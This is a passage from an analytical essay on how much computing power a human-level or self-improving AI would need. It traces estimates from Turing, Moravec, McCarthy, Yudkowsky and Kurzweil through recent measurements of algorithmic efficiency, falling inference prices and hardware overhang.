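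Four months later, another list member asked how many instructions per second a singularity would need. Yudkowsky replied that his current thinking was 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the figure he had given nine months earlier. He also required each processor to run at 10^9 ops or more, and preferably at 10^12. A minimum for each processor makes sense because some steps of a calculation have to wait for the results of others, and adding more slow processors doesn't speed up those steps. Reaching the total would take a million processors at the minimum speed or a thousand at the preferred speed.

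Yudkowsky didn't explain why the total had fallen. But 10^15 ops divided among Blue Gene's 1,048,576 processors is just under 10^9 for each, so both the total and the minimum per processor match IBM's plan. He may have been describing the machine he hoped to use. If so, the April figure reflects what he thought he could work with, not a new estimate of what a mind requires.

His figure for memory was at least 10^12 bytes, and probably more. That minimum is a hundredth of the 10^14 bytes that Moravec attributed to the brain's synapses. It is also only one byte for every thousand operations per second, a thousandth of what Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS would require.

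### Developing an AI and letting it take off

Yudkowsky wrote in December 1999 that any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to Blue Gene. He was more worried that programmers might need powerful hardware to develop the AI to the point where it could rewrite its own code, or even to work out its architecture. Programmers need to run a design to find out what is wrong with it, as Moravec had learned with his robot vehicle.

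In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky in effect planned to find the take-off threshold by trial rather than naming a number. The researchers would develop the AI until it showed flashes of real creativity but was clearly limited by its hardware, and then look for a better machine. The hardware in the institute's basement might already be adequate. If not, they might rent an adequate machine for a few days at a cost of "a couple of million bucks". If even the best machine they could get failed, they would continue their research and try again when a significantly better supercomputer appeared.

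In May 2001, Spike Jones suggested that a seed AI written that year would lack the hardware for a fast singularity. Yudkowsky answered that the Internet already had enough computing power. He said a seed AI would either have enough and quickly become superintelligent, or have too little and "hum around" with no significant effect on society. He ruled out a slow singularity because he thought an AI able to cause one would already be past the threshold for a fast one.

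Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed out that the AI might need the Internet's computers to become superhuman, but be unable to use such an awkward network until it already was. He noted that, in Yudkowsky's view, the AI would need superhuman ability only in designing software. Yudkowsky conceded that if it lacked even that, there would be no singularity until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer.

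He considered this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. He thought an AI that could take off with the whole Internet would improve enough in a month or two to take off on the fastest supercomputer, and in another month or two to take off on whatever machine its programmers had used. In February 1999 he had put the supercomputer at least 21 years behind the Internet, but that estimate was about how soon hardware would improve, while the later one was about software. The Internet had millions of times as many computers as a small laboratory, so the AI's efficiency would have to improve by a similar factor in two to four months, and he offered no evidence that it could.

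The lowest of his figures caused a misunderstanding. In August 2001 Charles Hixson recalled that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) had put the minimum for a seed AI at 32 processors running at 2 GHz. He calculated that about $10,000 would buy twice that much by the end of the year. Eugene Leitl, a frequent critic of such estimates, asked why the minimum should not be 42 processors, or 420. He added that an intelligent program would be limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can reach the processors), so adding processors to the same connection would not help.

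Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example. It was for an AI in development, and he had chosen hardware that people could afford at the time. If human equivalence were that cheap, he wrote, "we probably really would have AI by now". At one operation per cycle, the 32 processors would perform 6.4 × 10^10 ops, about 1/15,000 of his figure from April 2000.

Much later, Yudkowsky gave an even lower estimate. The LessWrong forum post *is it possible to prevent agi* reports that he estimated a home computer from 1995 could run a human-level AI. By Moravec's ratings, such a computer performed at most about 10^8 ops, a billionth of the figure Yudkowsky gave in July 1999.

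### A calculation from neural-network hardware

Billy Brown, who also answered Davis's question in February 1999, started from an existing machine, while most of these arguments started from the brain or from a program nobody had written. Genobyte had built his example, the CAM-Brain Machine, to simulate networks of simplified neurons. Its 72 chips with rewirable circuits simulated 1,152 neurons at ten million steps a second. By switching between sets of neurons, it could instead simulate 37 million of them at about 300 steps a second each, roughly the speed of real neurons.

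Brown then worked out how many of these machines engineers could connect:

1. Two machines fit in a cabinet, and fast optical links could join about 100 cabinets. He put the result at around 10^9 neurons. (Two hundred machines with 37 million neurons each would make 7.4 × 10^9, so he rounded down a long way.)
2. If the artificial brain consisted of separate units that exchanged less data with one another than their own parts did, it could be about ten times larger.
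3. With a couple of years to build a special network, engineers could connect hundreds of units and make each one ten times larger. That gives about 10^12 simplified neurons, for several billion dollars.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and Brown assumed that each does much more than a simplified neuron. He therefore judged the machine roughly equal to one brain. Davis had defined superintelligence as a thousand times the brain's synapses firing at a thousand times the speed, which is equivalent to a million brains. Brown concluded that this was well out of reach for neural-network machines.

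One advantage of his method is that it specifies how many parts the machine would need and how they would be connected. He found that communication was the limit, since each machine needed 400 megabytes a second to exchange signals with its neighbors. But he had to guess how much data the units of a brain exchange, and asked Anders Sandberg for help. His comparison with the brain also depends on how many simplified neurons it takes to replace a real one, which he did not estimate. And a neural network the size of a brain might not be able to improve itself.

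Robert Bradbury raised the issue of communication again in April 2000, when he replied to Yudkowsky's figure of 10^15. Bradbury suspected that the best measure of the brain's capacity was the bandwidth between its neurons, and that machines would have to match it. Yudkowsky had specified processor speed and memory but no bandwidth, so a machine could meet his requirements and still move data too slowly. AI Impacts later tried to estimate the brain's capacity from the communication between neurons.

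Bradbury also thought that 10^15 might be far too high, because researchers would find ways to do the mind's work with less computation as they came to understand it. He mentioned a six-dollar chip that tracked moving objects, as well as programs that recognized speech and printed text. All of them probably ran on hardware slower than the brain areas that do the same work. These examples are evidence that software can be more efficient than the brain at particular tasks, but they are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because none of the programs had to understand or rewrite anything.

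### Hardware in place of understanding

Yudkowsky thought that the less a programmer understood minds, the more hardware they would need. In August 2001 he wrote that a profitable company that knew what it was doing could have afforded enough hardware to begin developing an AI in 1995. Without that knowledge, the company would probably need substantially more computing power than a human mind has.

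His most extreme example was a Moon made of "computronium", a hypothetical material in which all the matter serves as computing hardware. Leitl had brought it up to argue that more computing makes AI easier only up to a point. Even with such a Moon, he wrote, it would take "a whole lot of hard work" to get a dangerous mind. Yudkowsky doubted that it would take either of them as much as a week. They could let programs evolve, giving each one as much computing power as millions of brains. It might even be enough to start with a single program that copies itself with errors, as in Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for computer time and memory. The programmer would then hardly have to understand intelligence.

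Human intelligence also arose without a designer, which gives this idea some support. But Yudkowsky had no estimate of how much computing evolution needs, and his example doesn't require one because a Moon of computronium is so large.

In *The Plan to Singularity* he had proposed a more modest version, a "brute-force" seed AI that would search huge numbers of possible improvements on molecular-scale computers. He based it on Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second (the actual rate was about 200 million positions) to Kasparov's two. If a machine with a billionth of Kasparov's judgment could beat him by searching more, perhaps a program with little insight could improve itself the same way. But a chess program can easily evaluate lines of play because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, while a program trying out changes to its own mind has no such test. Yudkowsky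 left open whether the method would work for human intelligence.

### A brain estimate multiplied by a guess

Yudkowsky's reasoning in *Singularity Analysis* comes down to a short formula:

take-off threshold = computing power of the brain × power the program needs, in brains

Bostrom's range for the brain was 10^14 to 10^17 ops, and Yudkowsky's two cases put the other factor between 0.1 and 100. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 ops and the high values 10^19, a millionfold range. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would take thirty years to grow that much.

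Different guesses can also produce the same threshold. Yudkowsky's 10^15 is ten times Moravec's figure for the brain but a hundredth of Bostrom's upper figure. Someone who accepts it could therefore expect a seed AI to use computing power less efficiently than a brain, if they trust Moravec's figure, or far more efficiently, if they trust Bostrom's.

Neuroscience can narrow only the first factor. The second depends on how good the programmers are, and in 1998 the only way to learn about it was to build programs that did more and more of what a brain does, as Hughes and Bradbury both suggested in different ways. Even a working human-level program would show only how much computing human-level ability takes, not whether each improvement leads to another at least as large.

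### Kurzweil's threshold and the year 2045

Kurzweil started from his figure of 10^26 calculations per second for all of humanity and asked when machines would far exceed it, rather than when one program could improve itself. Charles Stross used a similar kind of threshold in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), where the singularity comes once the solar system has one MIPS of computing per gram of matter.

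In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the date of the singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 book as 2045 "or somewhere around then". Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil's figure of a billion comes from yearly spending on computing. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by mid-century, equivalent to the whole human race, and he put the world's spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending would buy the equivalent of a billion human races.

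*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the book, gives a formula for what $1,000 buys, which makes it possible to check the date:

calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Applying the formula to $1,000 and to a trillion dollars gives these results:

| Year | $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | $1 trillion buys (human races) |
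|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^16 | 0.1 |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 1 |
| 2037 | 10^21 | 10,000 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24 million |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 1 billion |

By this formula, a year's spending in about 2026 would buy as much computing power as the whole human race has, and a year's spending in 2049 would buy a billion times as much. In 2045, it would buy about one-fortieth of that billionfold amount. Kurzweil expected spending to grow, which would close part of the gap, and under the formula computing power grows by a factor of 40 in four years anyway.

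The estimate of the brain's computing power matters little here for the same reason. If Kurzweil had used his figure of 10^19 for each brain instead of 10^16, $1,000 would match the human race in about 2055 instead of 2049. His choice of how far machines must surpass humanity matters much more because it accounts for the 23 years between 2026 and 2049. He had no calculation showing that technical change would outrun human understanding at a billion times human intelligence rather than at ten or a thousand times. He also counted all purchased computing as intelligence, which assumes that it would run software as capable as the brain's.

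## How far can better software lower the threshold?

A program that does the same job with a tenth of the computation needs a tenth of the hardware, so better software can lower any of the thresholds. In language models, the computation needed for a given result seems to have fallen by a factor of at least two or three a year, and perhaps ten. But much of this gain may appear only in very large models, and nobody knows where the fall would stop. Early writers had no such measurements and argued about whether hardware or programming was the main obstacle.

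### Programming or power?

Alan Turing thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was programming. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would do well at passing for a person in a typed conversation. He put the brain's storage at between 10^10 and 10^15 digits, but he thought that most of it probably held visual impressions and that higher thought used very little. He also thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough, so the remaining task was to write the program. Based on his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they never had to throw any work away.

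Moravec took nearly the opposite view in his 1976 essay. He compared AI to flight, which is very hard to achieve with a weak engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." Engineers who have a powerful engine can refine the wings after some experience with bad airplanes. He believed that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but had computers too slow to run them, so they spent their time looking for more efficient methods that might not exist. Faster machines would let them compare crude methods by experiment, and the crude programs would help to write better ones.

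Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, replied later that month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. But he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

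McCarthy also used Moravec's figures against him. A PDP-10 applying a thousand operators to a picture, at 160 seconds each, would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours. McCarthy reasoned that if a brute-force solution existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture.

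The calculation shows that Moravec had estimated how much computing power vision takes but had no program that would use that much. Speed still mattered, because a programmer has to run a program many times to get it right, and at two days a run Moravec could have managed fewer than 200 runs a year. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in computing power. Both men could have been right, since McCarthy was mostly describing what a computer could do with an ideal program and Moravec was describing how people would find one.

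### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 Moravec also had a historical argument. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which he considered barely insect power. Computers became much cheaper in those years, but AI groups had less to spend on each one. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. After 1990 the price of a typical machine fell more slowly, and researchers got faster computers. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and passed 100 MIPS in 1997, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country.

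If this is right, the slow progress before 1990 is only weak evidence that the software is hard to write, because researchers were trying to reproduce human abilities on machines that were, by Moravec's estimate, a hundred million times too slow.

In the *Journal of Transhumanism*'s commentary, Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer that any researcher has. If it depends on the typical one, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best one, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast machine before 1990. Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need fast computers, and had chosen problems where the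 obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress on those problems might not track computer speed, even if progress in Moravec's examples did.

Moravec replied that AI researchers never had the money for supercomputers, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need them. He thought these pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intelligence was unconscious and required both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion ops (10^14), which was his estimate for the brain. So even Moravec didn't expect hardware at the threshold to produce human-level AI by itself.

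Moravec then built a small model of the trade-off between the number of researchers and the computing power each one has. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves annually. Each researcher's machine reaches the required 100 million MIPS in year 20. If ten researchers shared the entire hardware budget, each would have a hundred times as much computing power and would reach that level in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck.

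Hanson answered that the model still needed the number of trials and a formula for how fast a given number of researchers and machines could complete them. Unless the formula included some penalty for adding people, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. Neither man had data for such a formula.

Two other readers doubted that hardware was the constraint. Duch recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a large AI program of the 1980s, had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that little had come of it. The systems architect Dan Clemmensen proposed copying Deep Blue's 256 chess-position evaluators onto reprogrammable chips at about $20 each. He guessed that for less than $6,000, an engineer could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS and use it for other tasks.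 The hardware for human-level AI would then already exist, leaving "merely" the programming. His proposal would have given a desktop computer in 1998 a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec thought necessary, although chips of this kind lose much of their advantage on tasks that don't divide into many identical small steps.

### Dividing by software efficiency

In the same commentary, Sandberg asked how much algorithms matter. Moravec didn't answer, but the dependence is easy to write down:

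hardware needed = today's requirement ÷ gain in software efficiency

If software becomes g times as efficient each year, it is g^n times as efficient after n years. Suppose a program already does some job but needs a thousand times more computing than its users can afford. The computing a dollar buys has recently grown about 49% a year, and at that rate they would wait 17 years. If software also becomes three times as efficient each year, a rate that several measurements support, the combined gain is 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5 times, a year, and the wait falls to under five years.

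The early forecasts counted only the hardware part of this improvement, but dividing one of their brain estimates by software progress would be a mistake. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough "given the right software", so the figure already assumes a good program. Ten years of threefold annual progress would divide it by 59,000 and leave 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is about the speed of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer that *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* rates at 1.35 × 10^10. The formula would give this answer even if no such program could exist, because it sets no lower limit above zero on the requirement. It works best for tasks that a program can already do, where "today's requirement" can be measured.

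### Measuring progress in language models

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much it reduces the training compute (the total computation used to create a model) needed to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho explains the methods in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If a new method reaches the same score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with a third of the training compute, it is three times as efficient. To estimate progress, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of ability, such as a benchmark score.

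One approach to measuring software progress is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fit a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and time across many systems. Both have little data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark. Lines through a few points can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement per year. The statistical approach depends on its assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2024 paper that every laboratory has equally good software at a given time, and Ho now accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that this could be badly wrong. Whitfill calculates that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's figure.

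Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate covers all of a model's training, including the later stages that teach it to reason at length. One of his checks compares GPT-3, from 2020, with a much newer OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain a year.

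Some estimates are lower and others are higher. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes lists three in which the computation required halves every six to eight months, an improvement of about three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute used to train any model that has reached each level of ability. It fits a line for each level and averages the slopes with subjective weights, which gives a sixtyfold improvement a year, or a halving every two months.

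This last figure is for catching up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. Developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. A threshold for the start of a singularity concerns the first model to reach an ability, and distillation reduces the compute needed for that model much less than for later ones.

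Better data may account for much of the rest. At tenfold a year, software would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, even though their designs are fairly similar. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the gain came from data, and Ho finds this plausible. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models to suit the tasks they care about. If so, part of the measured gain comes from better preparation for particular tasks, which may help less when a machine has to learn something it wasn't prepared for.

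### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions caused this. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but all the changes together, including the one to the basic design, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

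Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger models. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text in order and keep a running memory of it. Transformers, which replaced them, compare the words in a passage with one another directly. When the team trained both kinds at several sizes, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training text, which again matters more in large models.

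Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following gains:

- 352 times from the change to Transformers
- 3.7 times from the better division between model size and text
- 2.6 times from everything else

The product is about 3,400, or roughly 2.1 times a year. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times as large.

So the divisor in the formula depends on the size of the task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain was only a factor of about 20 for training runs of 10^16 FLOP. By their definition of efficiency, a result that once took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP now takes about 4 × 10^18, while one that took 10^16 now takes 5 × 10^14. Better software has reduced large requirements by a much greater factor than small ones. Moore's law would have given a factor of 32 in ten years, so someone with a small computer may have gained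 more from hardware than from algorithms.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM partly supports both sides of the 1976 dispute. It fits Moravec's claim that powerful machines would lead people to better methods, because a researcher with only small machines could easily have overlooked the advantage. It also fits McCarthy's claim that power without new ideas might fail, because an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match the Transformer.

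The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends across five orders of magnitude. They also found little research on how to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Scale also cannot explain everything, since models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

### Falling prices

A threshold in operations per second concerns running a program that already exists. Prices are therefore a better measure than training compute, because AI companies charge for running their models, and prices have fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

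Roodman and Bye's most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The faster drop fits a pattern across their data, in which the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

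If so, part of the early fall reflects lower profit margins rather than less computation. Companies may also sell at a loss to win customers, as a reader of their article pointed out. Hardware has also become cheaper, with computing per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about nine for software, margins and subsidies together.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. To limit the effect of changing profit margins, it then looked only at open models, which anyone can run and many companies sell at competing prices. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, it attributed a fall of about threefold a year to algorithmic progress.

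Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly across the whole market. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to compare models of equal quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Roodman and Bye probably found a faster fall partly because they followed the cheapest model at each level, while many customers pay more than the minimum. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write enough extra text for each task to cancel out the lower price per word. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly figure by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of its size.

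| Estimate | What it tracks | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given result, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from known inventions | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, including later stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing model | 60× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3× |
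| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price for a given benchmark score | 13× |
| Zhu | Market price at a given quality | 2.1× |

Of these, the threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* best fits a threshold in operations per second, because it concerns running a model and leaves out hardware. This rate may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that much of the saving comes from smaller models, and that a model below some size probably cannot have a given ability.

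### What happens if the software arrives late?

If programming is the main obstacle, hardware keeps improving while the program remains unwritten. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg worked out a consequence of this in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They start from an argument, which they attribute to Moravec, Vinge and others, that computing power beyond the brain's will become cheap within a few decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

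Critics attack the second step, and Shulman and Sandberg had doubts about it themselves. Sandberg summarized their case in a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that AI needs rare insights that must come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

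They then asked how much spare hardware would exist when the first human-level program ran. If hardware is the obstacle, that program will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so an intelligence explosion would at first grow only as fast as Moore's law. If software is the obstacle, computers will already be much more powerful than the program needs when it arrives, and its makers could immediately run many copies or run it at high speed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) takes its title from the term for this surplus. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, drew the same conclusion about speed, because a program, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware.

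The size of the overhang follows from the delay:

number of copies = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the software arrives 15 years after its makers could first afford hardware for one copy. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, they could run about a thousand copies for the same money. At the slower recent growth rate of 49% a year, they could run about 400.

Sandberg concluded that people who expect the software soon should expect a gradual singularity, and those who expect it late should expect a sudden one. He thought a late but smooth transition was hard to argue for. The late case worried him because society would have little warning and the leading project would have reasons to neglect safety. He considered speeding up brain emulation research so that human-level minds would arrive while hardware was still scarce. He even considered slowing Moore's law, though he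 doubted anyone would want to.

The argument for a gradual early singularity leaves out software progress after the first program runs. If efficiency tripled each year and computing per dollar grew 49%, the makers of the first copy could run about 400 copies after four years for the same money. A 15-year delay would have let them start with about as many. In 1998, Yudkowsky described a faster version, in which a wasteful program frees most of its hardware by becoming more efficient. An early singularity could therefore also be abrupt if the first program was inefficient enough.

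The world already has a very large stock of hardware that future software could use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they all use cheap models. This is an upper bound for the programs of 2026. The number of human-level programs that the same hardware could run depends on how little computing power each one can run on.

### How low could the threshold go?

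Byrnes argued in detail for a very low requirement in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asked how much computing it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work to make it efficient. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics chip then on sale, could run such an AI at human speed. The chip performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

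Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and chose the lower values. With 10^14 synapses each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. Carlsmith had allowed up to 100 FLOP for each signal, but Byrnes thought one was enough, which makes at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argued that the true requirement could be about a hundred times lower, because this figure still includes the work of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop does vastly more work when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than when it multiplies them directly. He admitted that he had no justification for the factor of a hundred.

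Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behavior perfectly took a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Programs that only had to play the same games well enough ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, more than a hundred times slower than the 3-gigahertz machine. Writing them took people who knew which details of the console mattered to the games, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about the brain yet.

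Memory could be a harder limit than speed. Byrnes guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores roughly the knowledge in a 2022 language model, which he thought would compress to 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or about 10 gigabytes. A person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The RTX 4090 can read a thousand gigabytes a second, so it could read all of it a hundred times a second.

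In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The chip has only 24 gigabytes of memory and could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. Byrnes stood by his probabilities, partly because a person uses only a small part of their memory at any moment.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that if the brain's knowledge can fit into far less space than its synapses occupy, a computer might have to do much more work to use it in that form. He thought that training such an AI would take about a thousand graphics chips, because of memory rather than speed. Byrnes answered with a rough comparison in which GPT-3, with its compact storage, used about a tenth of the computation the brain uses for each "thought". Nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 is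 like a third of a second of human thought, as his comparison assumes.

A reader of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepted the figure of 10^14 signals a second but objected that a graphics chip handles them very differently from a brain. In the brain, few synapses are active at once and each stores its own strength, whereas a graphics chip has to fetch its data from separate memory. If it had to fetch one byte for each signal, it would need 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times what the RTX 4090 can deliver. Byrnes's estimate therefore works only if programmers can avoid storing and reading every synapse.

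He worried most that researchers might miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much more hardware. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a higher requirement. The median of their 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his figure, even though their machine would have to meet a lower standard than von Neumann's.

Chess gives some reason to think the brain could be a poor guide to how much computing power is needed. Byrnes reports that Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network seems to have fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Evolution did not design people to play chess or do science, and Christiano thought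 it conceivable that a mind no more powerful than a crow's, but built for science and engineering, would beat people at both. But nobody can tell whether science, like chess, can be done well with far less computing power than the brain has until someone builds software that does science well.

Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent programmer could probably get human-equivalent intelligence out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. For human programmers, his figure was a 1995 home computer, and he expected them to need a hundred to a thousand years to come close to it. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim. One critic of the 286 claim noted that a few operations on every point of a video image would be too much for the processor. This is a good objection for a machine that has to see, but not for one that does science using only text. Byrnes added that the 286 could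 address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspected was too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* also looks for a firm lower limit in memory. A Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, has 64 kilobytes. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, so without compression the machine could not hold even half of an ordinary vocabulary, let alone the meanings. The essay argues that 512 kilobytes would still be too little for fluent language. It also calls the Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 with 8 megabytes and 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, "reasonably safe", because programmers have had such machines for nearly fifty years without creating a human-level AI. This is weaker evidence, since they may not have found the right program.

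At the high end, the essay treats it as fairly certain that a supercomputer with 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 2.4 trillion times the speed of the Commodore 64, could run a superintelligent AI, given the right program. Turing's 125 megabytes lies in the uncertain range between these two machines, above the Cray-1 and below the 4-gigabyte Raspberry Pi, which the essay could not classify as safe or dangerous. To narrow that range, the essay proposes finding the smallest computer that can still play chess or Go at an expert level. Such tests would show how far programmers can shrink an existing program, but applying them to human-level AI would first require a working program.

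## Does the cost of creating a mind matter more than the cost of running it?

The computation needed to create a mind matters more for the date of the first human-level machine, since someone has to create a mind before anyone can run it. Nearly all the early estimates gave only the speed at which a finished mind would have to run, and left out the total computation it would take to find the right program or train one.

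### From a rate to a total

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a rate. To turn it into a total, suppose that a machine has to learn for as long as a person does, through a thirty-year childhood and youth:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 10^24 FLOP

If training a mind takes as much computation as a thirty-year human upbringing, a computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s would need thirty years to do it. Developers who want to finish in a hundred days need about 110 times as much hardware, which can then run 110 copies of the mind at human speed. If training takes a thousand times more computation than a human upbringing, they need a thousand times more hardware to finish on time, and can then run 110,000 copies. So a mind that takes more computation to create probably arrives later, but in larger numbers.

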